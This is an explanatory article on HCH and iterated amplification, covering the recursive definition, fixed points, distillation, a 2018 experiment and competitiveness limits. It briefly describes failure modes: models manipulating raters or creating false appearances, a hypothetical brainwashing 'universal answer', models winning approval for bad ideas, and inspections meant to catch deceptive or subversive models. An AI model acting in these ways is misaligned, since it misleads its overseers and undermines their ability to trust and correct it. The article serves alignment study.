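# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH): what iterated amplification aims at, and whether it is capable enough

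## What is HCH, and what problem was it meant to solve?

HCH is an idealised question-answering system in the theory of AI alignment. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym contains itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined the system in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he first posted in January 2016 and reposted in 2018. Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of perfect copies of one person. It serves as a standard for iterated amplification, Christiano's method of training an AI model towards the answers HCH would give.

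### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Developers training a machine-learning system need some measure of how well it is doing. For Go, a program can supply the measure by checking who won. For labelling photographs, people can supply it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which neither method works, such as setting economic policy, advancing science or managing the security of a large computer network. It describes some of these tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can't perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge an AI that does. Waiting to see how things turn out is slow. In the paper's example of two rival designs for a city's transit system, each new data point on long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

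In such cases, developers often pick a stand-in that they can measure now. For example, users' reported satisfaction might track a product's long-term benefit to society fairly well. But a system that learns to maximize satisfaction ratings may create false appearances or manipulate the raters. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

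This difficulty remains. Developers tune chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that this feedback may become unreliable as models surpass their supervisors. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) says that no single expert can verify a superhuman system's answer from end to end. Steven Byrnes, who regards iterated amplification as a dead end, gives an example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and the human who should approve or reject the plan has no idea what the phrase means. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated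 AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 definition, the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI.

There is a conceptual problem behind the practical one. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano counts an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill, so an assistant who buys apples because she mistakenly believes her employer likes them is still aligned with him. Christiano admits that "what H wants", where H is the person in charge, is a murky phrase, and it gets murkier when H has never thought about the matter or couldn't understand it if she did. H then has no existing opinion for the AI to follow, and HCH is a proposal for filling that gap.

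### Hugh and his machine

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer a question if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

This process forms a tree. At the top, one Hugh reads the original question and has a fixed time, say an hour, to write an answer. Each time he types a question into the machine, a branch opens below him, starting with a fresh Hugh who sees only that question. The new Hugh has his own hour and his own machine, and can open branches of his own. When he finishes, his answer goes back to the Hugh who asked. The upper Hugh's clock stops while the branch below him works, so waiting uses none of his hour. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorses as a reasonable account of his views, describes an infinite tree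 of people in boxes who break questions down and pass them to people in other boxes.

The machine imitates Hugh, so it is wrong wherever Hugh, with his helpers, would be wrong. Each Hugh in the tree thinks for at most an hour, but the hours add up quickly. If each Hugh asks ten questions and the tree is ten levels deep, it holds about 1.1 billion Hughs.

A small example of Christiano's shows what the splitting looks like. The question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A weak question-answering system, asked directly, replies that it doesn't know. A person with twenty seconds and access to that system can do better:

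- She asks how one quantifies solubility in water, and learns that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
- She asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre. The reply is 360 grams.
- She asks the same about sugar, and the reply is 2 kilograms.

She divides one figure by the other and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. The weak system could produce each piece of this answer but could not combine them. Amplification makes a stronger system out of a weaker one by having a person call the weaker system several times and combine the results. In HCH, each call goes to another copy of the same person. A copy asked about sugar can give the figure if she knows it, or split the question further. Each copy passes her answer back to the copy who asked, until the top copy has what she needs.

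However, splitting a question can't supply a fact that no copy knows or can find out in the time allowed, such as the solubility of salt. Christiano makes this point in *implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay on the same idea, with the exact weight of Mars as his example, but he doubts that this limit matters much. The tree can still give a good answer to someone who asks what to do next, and that answer may be to run an experiment.

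The transit example is closer to the questions that motivated the idea. To compare two designs, a person might ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of riders, and the one about cost leads to questions about interest rates on debt. Somebody then has to make value judgments about how to weigh a cheaper design against a more reliable one and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues keep a human in the process because there is no outside measure of a good answer to such questions. The standard comes only from how the person splits the question and combines the replies.

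### The person and the clock

Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's 2018 repost, observed that HCH is a family of systems with two parameters, the human and the time that each copy has to think. HCH with a physicist and a day per question differs from HCH with a schoolchild and five minutes. Specifying HCH fully also requires setting how much the copies may pass to each other. In the earlier essay, they could pass files of up to a gigabyte. Christiano later distinguished weak HCH, in which copies pass only short messages, from strong HCH, in which they can also pass pointers to things too large to read.

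How well HCH works depends heavily on parameters such as who the human is and how much time they have. Christiano's own worst case is a tree with a four-year-old at every point, asked about political economy. He writes in *implementing our considered judgment* that the answer would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies took part. An adult with only a few seconds per question would also do badly. He hopes there is a threshold somewhere above this. A capable adult with a few days knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply, so she can borrow methods she didn't start with.

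Chess does seem to have such a threshold. The child would play terribly even with unlimited help from copies, while an adult who worked through the positions systematically would probably play perfectly. But the rules of chess generate all the subquestions, and political economy has no such rules. Christiano claims only "a good chance" that adults are above the threshold for questions of that kind. He concedes that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults would also get the wrong answer, though perhaps a much wiser one than they would reach alone.

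### How the recursion ends

In a comment on the 2018 post, Richard Kennaway raised the natural worry that nobody in the tree ever does any work. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the next one. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine goes unused.

The notation of Christiano's earlier essay helps here. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that results when the person answers each question with J available to call. The machine in HCH is then a J that satisfies

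J = R[J]

which means that consulting it and thinking further changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided answers may be random. It does not guarantee that there is only one. Suppose Hugh simply passes every question on unchanged. Then R[J] equals J for every function J whatsoever, and the equation tells us nothing about what the machine would reply.

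The problem goes away if Hugh must either answer alone or ask only questions smaller than the one he was given, in some ordering that can't go down forever. He then answers the smallest questions without help, those answers determine his answers to slightly larger questions, and so on up until every answer is determined.

Chess is again a clear example. To find out whether White can force a win, the person asks about the position after each possible move, and the copies below do the same until they reach checkmates, which they can recognise without help. But chess positions can repeat, so a careless person could ask a series of questions that leads back to an earlier position. The copies could then judge a position in that loop to be won or lost when it is really a draw.

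Problems that don't divide neatly need more bookkeeping. A commenter named Vaniver gave the example of a Hugh who wants to prove a conjecture and sees that he could do it with lemmas A, B and C. He asks a separate copy of himself for each one. The copy who gets A may need three smaller lemmas, one of which may be easy enough to prove on the spot. Copies can pass down a record of how far the problem has already been divided, which shows when they are going in circles, and can report back that they made no progress. The method is wasteful because different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

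If Hugh breaks the rule, the problem is worse than an endless wait. Another commenter, cousin_it, suggested that one solution of the equation might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that without well-founded questions HCH has a whole class of solutions, even for a fixed H, and that he would not rely on a training method to find a good one. In the earlier essay, he had thought such an extreme case unlikely because he would answer some questions himself. The definition of HCH does not guarantee that the tree ends, or ends well, so both depend on Hugh's habits.

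Kennaway also objected that even when the recursion ends, it only gives the answer that an unaided Hugh would have reached, but faster. That would be a large gain if it were true. The tree of 1.1 billion Hughs with an hour each represents some 127,000 years of thought, which no unaided Hugh will ever have. It is uncertain whether a billion separate hours, connected only by typed messages, can replace one long stretch of thinking, and the definition doesn't settle this.

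### "Enlightened judgment"

Christiano had been looking for something like HCH for several years. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to specify exactly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of giving an AI a procedure for working out the right goal, instead of the goal itself. He did not think the result solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. In his later essay on considered judgment, he defined a person's considered judgment on a question as what she would conclude after a few days' work, with access to an oracle that already knew her considered judgment on every other question. HCH is a convenient name for this definition, and Christiano credits the suggestion of a recursive acronym to "Eliezer", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

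By 2016 Christiano was calling HCH "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment. This was a modest claim, only that no one had a better precise specification. In another version of the text, *Humans consulting HCH* on the explanatory website Arbital, he calls it a "pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* (2021) compares HCH with one rival, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. That definition describes a good outcome without explaining how to reach it, whereas HCH specifies a procedure in detail and leaves its supporters to argue that the outcome is good. Part of that argument is easy. Shimi suggests that enlightened judgment should not change without new information, and J = R[J] expresses this condition.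 Enlightened judgment should also draw on many perspectives, which the equation doesn't guarantee because that depends on which questions the person thinks to ask.

### Three uses of one definition

People who write about HCH often want different things from it, and Shimi sorts their purposes into three.

Some treat HCH as a philosophical ideal. They ask whether its answers fit our intuitions about good judgment and look for cases where they don't. Shimi takes one such case from Joe Collman's argument about AI debate, in which a human judges between AI systems that argue against each other. A person who cares a great deal about the world might ignore the question she was asked and report something more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer. That might be admirable, but it isn't an enlightened answer to the question.

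Computer scientists can treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. They replace the human with a formal rule, or with an oracle that has stated properties, and prove what the resulting tree can and can't compute. Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a formal theory of reasoning under limited computing power, is an example. Because this approach leaves out the human, a theorem about trees of ideal reasoners doesn't show that real people can split up real questions.

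HCH's remaining use, which gave it its place in AI safety, is as a target for training. Here researchers assume that HCH's answers are the ones we want, and ask how closely a real model can approach them and at what cost. If the training goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the finished agent approximates the behaviour of "an exponentially large team of copies of H", though it need not work through the tree to do so. The agent would also have to be competitive, meaning roughly as capable and as cheap to produce as the less safe AI that someone might otherwise build. Christiano was unsure from the start whether it would be. In the 2016 text he notes that the more guarded the human is at each point of the tree, the more likely the system is to reflect her interests, but the less it will be able to do.

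## How does amplification training approach HCH?

Nobody can assemble a billion Hughs, but a developer can set up the top of the tree, which is one person and a few helpers. Iterated amplification uses copies of an AI model as the helpers and trains the model to give the answers that the person and her helpers produce together. Copies of the improved model then become the helpers, and the process repeats.

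### One round of the loop

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. When the developer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), he calls the method imitative amplification. Each round has two steps:

1. Amplification: H reads a question, puts smaller questions to M, and uses the replies to write an answer.
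2. Distillation: the developer trains M on many such questions and answers, until M gives H's final answer directly and skips the smaller questions.

The new M then becomes H's helper. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical essay on the method, puts the process into one line. With M[n] for the model after n rounds, it reads

M[n+1] = Distil(Amp(M[n]))

In the salt and sugar example, M might learn in the first round how much of each a litre of water dissolves, because H knows those figures. In the second round H asks M for both figures and divides one by the other, and M learns to answer directly that sugar is about six times more soluble. In the third round H can get that comparison with a single call while working on a larger question, such as how to separate a mixture of the two.

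Distilling reduces the number of people needed. A ten-level tree has 1.1 billion people, but each training answer in the tenth round needs only one person and ten calls to M, just as in the second round, because M now stands in for every level below the top.

At the start M answers at random, so H has to rely on herself. Christiano and colleagues expect M to learn first to copy the answers that H can give unaided. H should then be able to split slightly harder questions into ones that M has learned to answer, and M should learn the results. As M improves, the team of H and M that it learns from also improves, so M's training target keeps changing.

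The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of M do only 10% better than one, M can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with problems that are hard to split into parallel parts.

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network could find alone, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. But iterated amplification has no outside check like the rules of a game, which determine who wins.

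### Why each round adds a level

Suppose that distillation is perfect, so that M[n+1] = Amp(M[n]), and that the untrained model M[0] returns only blanks. Then M[n] answers every question exactly as a tree with n levels of people would.

The proof is by induction. M[1] copies H working with a useless helper, so it matches a tree with one level. Suppose that M[n] matches a tree with n levels. In Amp(M[n]), H sits at the top and each question she asks goes to M[n], which answers like an n-level tree. Together they answer like a tree with n + 1 levels, so M[n+1], which copies them exactly, does too.

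Some questions stop changing early. If H and her copies can settle a question within three levels, M[3] gives the same answer as M[4] and every later model, because the extra levels go unused. If every question has some finite depth of this kind, the answers settle one by one, shallow questions first. The model they settle on satisfies

M = Amp(M)

This is the equation for Hugh's machine, J = R[J], in different letters, so the model is HCH. Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point of Amp. When every question has a finite depth, Amp has only one fixed point, for the same reason that Hugh's answers are settled if his questions keep getting smaller. But unless there is a maximum depth, no round completes the training, because there are always deeper questions left.

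Perfect distillation is a very strong assumption. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification leads to HCH only in the limit where the model predicts perfectly on all possible inputs. Reaching that limit would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

With finite data, the choice of training questions matters a great deal. Christiano and colleagues point out that they must cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up. For example, someone comparing two transit systems will eventually ask about interest rates. If the developer trained M only on questions about transit, the induction fails at that branch, because nothing guarantees that M's answer about interest rates will match the one H would have given.

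Distillation also loses some capability in each round. Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes the new model as stronger than the old one, but much weaker than the old one with amplification. So a hundred rounds of real training may approximate far fewer than a hundred levels of HCH.

The induction also doesn't show how M arrives at its answers. According to the FAQ, no agent in the process ever thinks like an HCH tree, and the closest resemblance is during amplification, when copies divide up a task. Zhu, who wrote the FAQ after many conversations with Christiano, says he is still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the trained agent's thinking.

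### Circular questions

When questions can lead back to themselves and the equation has many solutions, the training process determines which solution M reaches, if it reaches any. For example, if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, each round trains M to repeat its previous answers, so random starting answers persist throughout training.

Training can also fail to settle if H contradicts M. Suppose H passes a yes-or-no question to M unchanged and returns the opposite of its answer. If M answers yes, the next model answers no, and the one after that answers yes. The equation has a solution, which is to answer yes or no with equal probability, but training never reaches it from a model that starts with a definite answer. More generally, if messages have a maximum length and H always responds to the same messages in the same way, only finitely many question-answering rules are possible.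 Perfect training must then eventually repeat a rule, either by settling on one or by cycling through several forever.

cousin_it's "universal answer", the brainwashing text, was a worry about training too, since developers will approximate HCH by something other than simulating a lot of people. As Christiano conceded, someone has to do the work of ruling such a solution out.

The training loop partly keeps out texts that could brainwash H. If M[0] returns blanks and distillation is perfect, every word in the tree comes from some copy of H, so such a text can't appear unless one of the copies writes it. In practice neither condition holds. A real model starts with random outputs and makes errors in every round, and any of these could contain a text that H can't resist. Such a text probably has to be very specific to work, so a random error seems unlikely to produce one. It is easier to imagine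 a milder failure, in which M makes a confident mistake, H has no reason to question it, and M therefore learns it again in the next round.

### Versions that a developer could build

When Christiano defined HCH, he also defined three versions that don't need perfect copies of anyone.

In the predictor's version, P is a prediction algorithm, and HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Imitative amplification trains this version. In his comment on the 2018 post, Rafael Harth builds it up in stages, starting with P's learned prediction of the unaided human. Each stage needs its own training process, so the full HCHᴾ is again a limit that no developer reaches.

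HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. Take the question of whether a 300-page proof contains a mistake. To predict HCH, P estimates what an unlimited tree of people would conclude after checking every line. P might have learned from thousands of proofs that ones like this usually fail, and it could use that pattern even if no person has noticed it. In HCHᴾ, P predicts what one person would say after an hour in which she can ask P questions. The pattern matters only if it affects what she says, and P's answers to her are also predictions of what she would say after another such hour.

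Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is much easier to build. A developer can give a real person access to P, record what she says, and correct P where it guessed wrong. The developer can't do this for HCH, because nobody can run it to find out what it would have said. If P were perfect, both versions would give exactly HCH's answers. If P is imperfect, the errors in HCHᴾ also go into what the person reads, and so into the next prediction.

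Max-HCH replaces the predictor with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward. The algorithm searches for the output rated highest by a human who can consult max-HCH. A forum discussion, *don’t understand how imitation+RL brings Amplification closer to Debate*, describes the usual training setup. The model produces two answers to a question, and H judges which is better, asking the model subquestions to help her decide. Training pushes the model towards answers that H is likely to prefer. The model's answers to the subquestions are judged the same way, as if each subquestion were the original one.

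This removes a restriction of imitation. A model that imitates H proposes a bus route only if H, with her helpers, would have proposed it, whereas a model that maximises her rating can propose a route she would never have thought of, provided she can see that it is good. It can also propose a route that she rates highly by mistake. M = Amp(M) no longer describes the end of training, because Amp(M) now supplies ratings instead of answers to copy. The proof that imitative amplification leads to HCH therefore doesn't carry over to max-HCH.

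The algorithm could instead look for the output that HCH itself would rate highest. On the Arbital website, Christiano writes that this seems much more likely to yield good actions. But HCH never provides ratings, so there is no data for conventional training.

The third version replaces the algorithm with a market. Traders bet on what a human will say after consulting the market's own estimates, and the market's prediction is the answer.

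Christiano's wider plan for training safe AI combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation mainly gets each new agent started, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls it a common misconception that the plan consists only of running an assistant for longer, imitating the result and repeating. Most of the assurance that the agent is safe should come from rewarding it for work and explanations that its overseers approve of. The amplified previous agent inspects the new agent's reasoning at random, and the developer severely penalises the new agent for anything subversive. HCH is therefore an exact limit for only part of the plan, and a looser guide to the rest.

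### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested imitative amplification on five small computing problems. They chose problems a program can solve so they could check the results, but didn't give M the correct answers during training. A short hand-written program took the place of H and split up the questions.

| Task | Typical question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after 40 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Find where it is after 20 repeats, then where that position leads after 20 more | 7,000 |
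| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions that build on one another? | Look up the definition of x, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
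| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows the levels clearly. H can always look up where a single shuffle sends an item, so she can work out two or three shuffles without M. For four to seven shuffles, she needs M to know the answers for two and three. Each further level doubles the range, and the fifth covers 32 to 63 shuffles. In training, M learned the levels in this order, as in the induction, but with a small loss of accuracy at each step. At every level, M was less accurate than Amp(M), which it was copying. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M was one level down, because H needed several correct replies from M to get one answer right.

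The experiment didn't use separate rounds. Four processes ran at the same time:

- H answered some questions with M's help, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and final answer.
- A second model learned from these records to predict what H would do.
- This predictor took H's place and, with M's help, answered a much larger number of questions.
- M learned from those answers.

The predictor needed constant retraining because H's next move depends on M's replies, which changed as M improved. To keep the training target steadier, the researchers used an average of M's recent versions as the helper instead of the latest one.

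M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The supervised model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, which the paper rounds to "tens of thousands". Amplification therefore takes much less of an expert's time, but M still needed somewhat more training steps than the supervised model. It trained on answers that the predictor and earlier versions of M had produced.

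Amplification needed roughly twice the computation per question. Each amplified answer took between three and ten calls to both M and the predictor. The researchers used each answer about ten times in training before discarding it, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. Training took no longer, because a second machine produced the answers in parallel.

In one of the five tasks, H breaks the rule about smaller questions. To find the first point on the path from x to y, she first asks M that same question. She then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks whether both candidates are next to x. If they are, she asks for distances and keeps the closer one. If neither is, she falls back on a random neighbour. A circular question can therefore work when H can test the reply and sometimes improve on it,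 neither of which is done by the Hugh who passes questions on unchanged.

The experiment shows that the loop can be stable and run with a manageable amount of computation when good ways of splitting the questions exist. It couldn't show whether they exist for questions that matter, since no human split anything. Christiano and colleagues state that the results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. OpenAI explains in its announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that using an actual human "introduces complications" and that it planned to do so later.

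The basic facts at the bottom of the tree were also unusually reliable. When H asked for one, such as where one shuffle sends an item, she immediately got the correct answer from the program rather than from M. People answering questions about economic policy have no such source of facts they can be certain about.

### Language models that learn from their own amplified answers

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models on answers that the models had produced using extra computation. Most of this work is unconnected to HCH, and a vote, an automatic check or the model itself usually replaces H. It is still useful evidence on whether the loop improves a model round after round.

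A maze experiment comes close to adding one level at a time. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model first learned from 5 million solved mazes with paths of up to nine steps. In each later round, it solved 50,000 mazes with paths one step longer and trained on its own solutions. When the researchers kept every solution, errors built up until the process collapsed. When they kept only solutions on which three models agreed, the model kept improving up to paths of 30 steps. Part of H's role in HCH is to notice when a reply looks wrong, and agreement between models, a crude substitute for that, was enough to prevent the collapse here.

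Agreement can also be the whole training signal. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The researchers then train the model to prefer the reasoning that led to the majority's answer, and can repeat the process with the improved model. This is amplification and distillation with a committee in place of H. It also has the problem of too many fixed points, because once all the copies agree on every question, the debate provides no further training signal, whether they are right or wrong. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model sets itself problems and learns partly from agreement among its own answers. The paper reports gains in arithmetic, algebra and programming, but warns that without outside grounding "models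 can reinforce their own errors".

Other projects avoid this by checking answers automatically. In *LADDER* (2025), a model invents easier variants of a hard problem, works up from them, and is rewarded for answers that a program can verify. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a small model that learned from selected outputs of its earlier generations. By the fifth generation, it had more than doubled its original performance in every planning domain tested, and later generations found much longer plans than the first could. The paper also gives a warning that applies to H: whoever selects the outputs in effect sets the model's goal, and if users do this indirectly, the developer may find that goal hard to control.

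The gains don't continue indefinitely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters raised its average score on competition mathematics from 21.39% to 66.39% in 30 training steps, but by step 50 the score had slipped to 65.21%. Its answers also grew from about 3,500 tokens (word fragments) at the start to 16,000 at step 30 and 20,000 at step 50. The model was therefore using much more computation per question, whereas distillation in Christiano's sense is supposed to produce the amplified answer with less computation.

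*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tests whether such a loop can take a model beyond what it could already do. The model trained on its own solutions to puzzles in a small programming language, after an exact checker had confirmed each solution. It improved from round to round, but when the original and trained models each had many attempts at every puzzle, the original overtook the trained one in every training run. Training had made good answers more frequent without expanding the range of puzzles the model could solve.

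That is a bad sign for self-training in general, though it bears only indirectly on HCH. Selecting correct answers can only make a model more likely to give answers it already produces occasionally. But when H splits a question into parts, she can reach an answer that M would never have produced in one attempt, as happened with the shuffles in 2018.

Systems in which a model hands parts of a task to copies of itself are closer in form to HCH. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes a small model trained to do this, but it learned from the recorded work of a 480-billion-parameter model, not from its own amplified answers. It mainly had to learn how to act at the top of the tree, which is H's job. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains all the copies in a tree together, and the model decides when to delegate and what to ask. Both still use the tree after training, whereas Christiano's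 method discards it.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that amplification was meant to solve. The final result of a task may be easy to check, but the model generates the subtasks itself, and nobody has correct answers for those. The paper therefore trains one model to split tasks, solve the pieces and write the criteria for marking them. An outside judge is used only to train the model to write criteria. The model's solving improved more when it was trained on its own marks than when it was trained directly on the judge's. The model thus does what the person who asks a subquestion does in HCH, which is to judge whether the reply is good, but it uses criteria that it learned from an outside judge.

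## In what sense does HCH limit what the trained model can do?

A model trained by amplification has to compete with models that other developers train in whatever way works best. Hubinger divides this requirement into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work for which people would otherwise want advanced AI.

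A method can pass one test and fail the other. A developer that is a year ahead of everyone else can use a method that adds six months to training and keep its lead, but a method that adds two years would put it behind, however good the resulting model. Microscope AI, another proposal that Hubinger reviews, has the opposite problem. Researchers train a purely predictive model, then study its internals to find out what it has learned about the data. Training the predictor is probably affordable, but the method produces better-informed people, who can't help with the many small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much.

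Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a developer who builds nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe. But building nothing also does nothing about the AI that others will build.

### The argument for a limit

Hubinger holds that the performance competitiveness of imitative amplification depends heavily on HCH, because HCH is where the training is designed to end up. Written out in steps, the argument is:

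1. Imitative amplification, carried to its limit, produces a model that answers every question as HCH would.
2. Such a model answers well only the questions that HCH answers well.
3. The model that a developer actually gets is no better than the model at the limit.
4. To be performance competitive, the model must answer certain hard questions well.

Therefore imitative amplification is performance competitive only if HCH answers those hard questions well.

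If distillation is perfect and questions never lead back to themselves, it follows by induction that training ends at HCH for a particular H, whom the developer chooses. An arbitrary person with no preparation may be very bad at splitting up hard tasks, but Hubinger points out that this doesn't matter as long as the people who supply the training data can do it. A developer who spends a month teaching H to break down legal questions is aiming at a more capable HCH than one who hires the first applicant and gives them no training.

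By definition, a perfect copy of HCH gives no better answers than HCH, though it may be far quicker and cheaper.

What people want from AI determines which hard questions matter. Hubinger expects imitation of human language, including any images and videos embedded in it, to work for general decision-making and other mostly intellectual tasks, but not for fine motor control. If most of the demand were for dexterous robots, even a very capable HCH would be a poor target. For intellectual tasks, he thinks the method should be competitive if H can always break a task she can't do into easier ones. It would fail if the work needed flashes of insight that no tree of people could reproduce.

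The weak step is assuming that a real model is no better than the ideal one. A limit need not be an upper bound, since the numbers 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on get as close to 1 as you like while all being greater than 1. Similarly, a partly trained model could beat HCH on some questions while falling far short on others.

### Two ceilings

The learning algorithm sets a second limit. Christiano observed that the versions of HCH a developer could build can't be more capable than the predictor, reinforcement learner or market inside them. This follows from their definitions. For example, HCHᴾ is a prediction made by P, so P can do anything HCHᴾ can do. He didn't know whether these versions would be equally capable, but he guessed that max-HCH probably could be and that the versions built on a predictor or a market probably couldn't.

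The learner's capacity always limits the trained model, while HCH's abilities are a strict limit only at the training optimum. Together, the two limits can be tighter than either alone. Suppose 100 tasks matter, of which HCH can do 70 and the learner could master 80 if a rival trained it in the most effective way. The two sets might share only 50 tasks. A model that copied HCH wherever it could, and had no other source of skill, would then do 50 tasks, while the rival's model would do 80. With an unlimited learner, the overlap would grow to 70, and only HCH's failures would limit the model.

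A learner that is too weak to match its target may also give answers that are worse than no answer. Suppose H and her helpers write a correct proof that M can't follow. By a crude measure of distance, M's best imitation might have the right length and vocabulary but be missing a necessary step. "I don't know" would be more useful but would count as further from the target. The developer could hold such questions back until M was ready for them, though M might never be ready for some.

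So the method at its optimum needs a capable HCH, but in practice a capable HCH isn't enough. Even with a strong learner, the training questions might miss whole subjects. The developer might also be unable to approve the model. In one version of the method, Hubinger has H and an earlier M regularly inspect the new M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. If models are too opaque to pass the inspection, the developer will have no model to deploy, however good HCH's answers would have been.

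### Where the limit loosens

Real training covers only some questions, and M's answers to the rest depend on how it generalises. Mostly this should make M worse. It can also make M better. Imagine that H gets long multiplications right nine times in ten and that her slips are scattered over many different wrong answers. A perfect copy of H slips just as often. A model that always gives the single most likely answer is right nearly every time. (A careful H would get the same benefit within HCH by asking several copies and taking the most common reply, so this is mainly an advantage over a careless HCH.)

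The argument for using HCH doesn't cover anything M does that HCH couldn't. Hubinger hopes that HCH is safe because it consists entirely of people, and the developer can control what those people do. The limit therefore applies most firmly to the abilities this argument covers. M may have others, but the developer needs a separate reason to trust them.

#### Compression

M can also outperform Amp(M), the team it learns from. Hubinger notes that this happens if M significantly compresses what Amp(M) is doing, and he thinks such compression is necessary for training competitiveness. M's training targets are Amp(M)'s answers, which are usually much weaker than HCH's.

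The shuffling task from the 2018 experiment shows the difference. M learned to handle 63 shuffles by progressing one level at a time. A model that discovered the general rule from examples with up to seven shuffles could handle 63 immediately. It would be well ahead of its teachers, but a deep enough tree could still give any answer it gave. Compression of this sort lets M match HCH sooner but not exceed it. It also makes the inspections harder, because a team that is at least as strong as M's targets may be weaker than M.

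#### Training on approval

Max-HCH, which Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, generally has a different limit, in which people alternate with models. The newest model maximises the approval of an H who consults an older model, that model maximises the approval of an H who consults a still older one, and so on down the tree.

Such a tree could be more capable than HCH if people are better at recognising good ideas than at producing them, or less capable if the models learn to win approval for bad ideas. The developer will notice a bad idea that fails as soon as somebody tries it, but if it takes ten years to fail, like a badly chosen transit system, the method may look much more competitive than it is. Any advantage over HCH also depends on limiting the size of HCH's tree, because an unlimited tree of people could in principle judge every possible proposal.

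Hubinger mentions a way to turn max-HCH back into HCH. H works out her own answer before she sees the model's, then scores the model by how close its answer is to hers. This works only if reading the model's answer doesn't change her view of what counts as close.

#### Adding reinforcement learning

A developer can also combine imitation with an outside reward. In one of Hubinger's proposals, M learns to copy Amp(M) and also to give H replies that help her do well in some environment, such as a game or a simulated business. Leaving aside a further penalty for dangerous behaviour, one can write the quantity that training minimises as

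w × (distance between M and Amp(M)) − (1 − w) × (reward that Amp(M) earns)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. What matters for the limit is where w ends up:

- If w rises to 1, the limit is HCH again. The reward may have helped M learn, but any skill that HCH lacks has to disappear by the end.
- If w falls to 0, the limit is whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and HCH is no longer a ceiling.

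The developer could instead let M pursue reward so long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. How much more this lets M do depends on how the developer measures distance. For example, changing one digit in a drug prescription hardly alters the text but could kill the patient.

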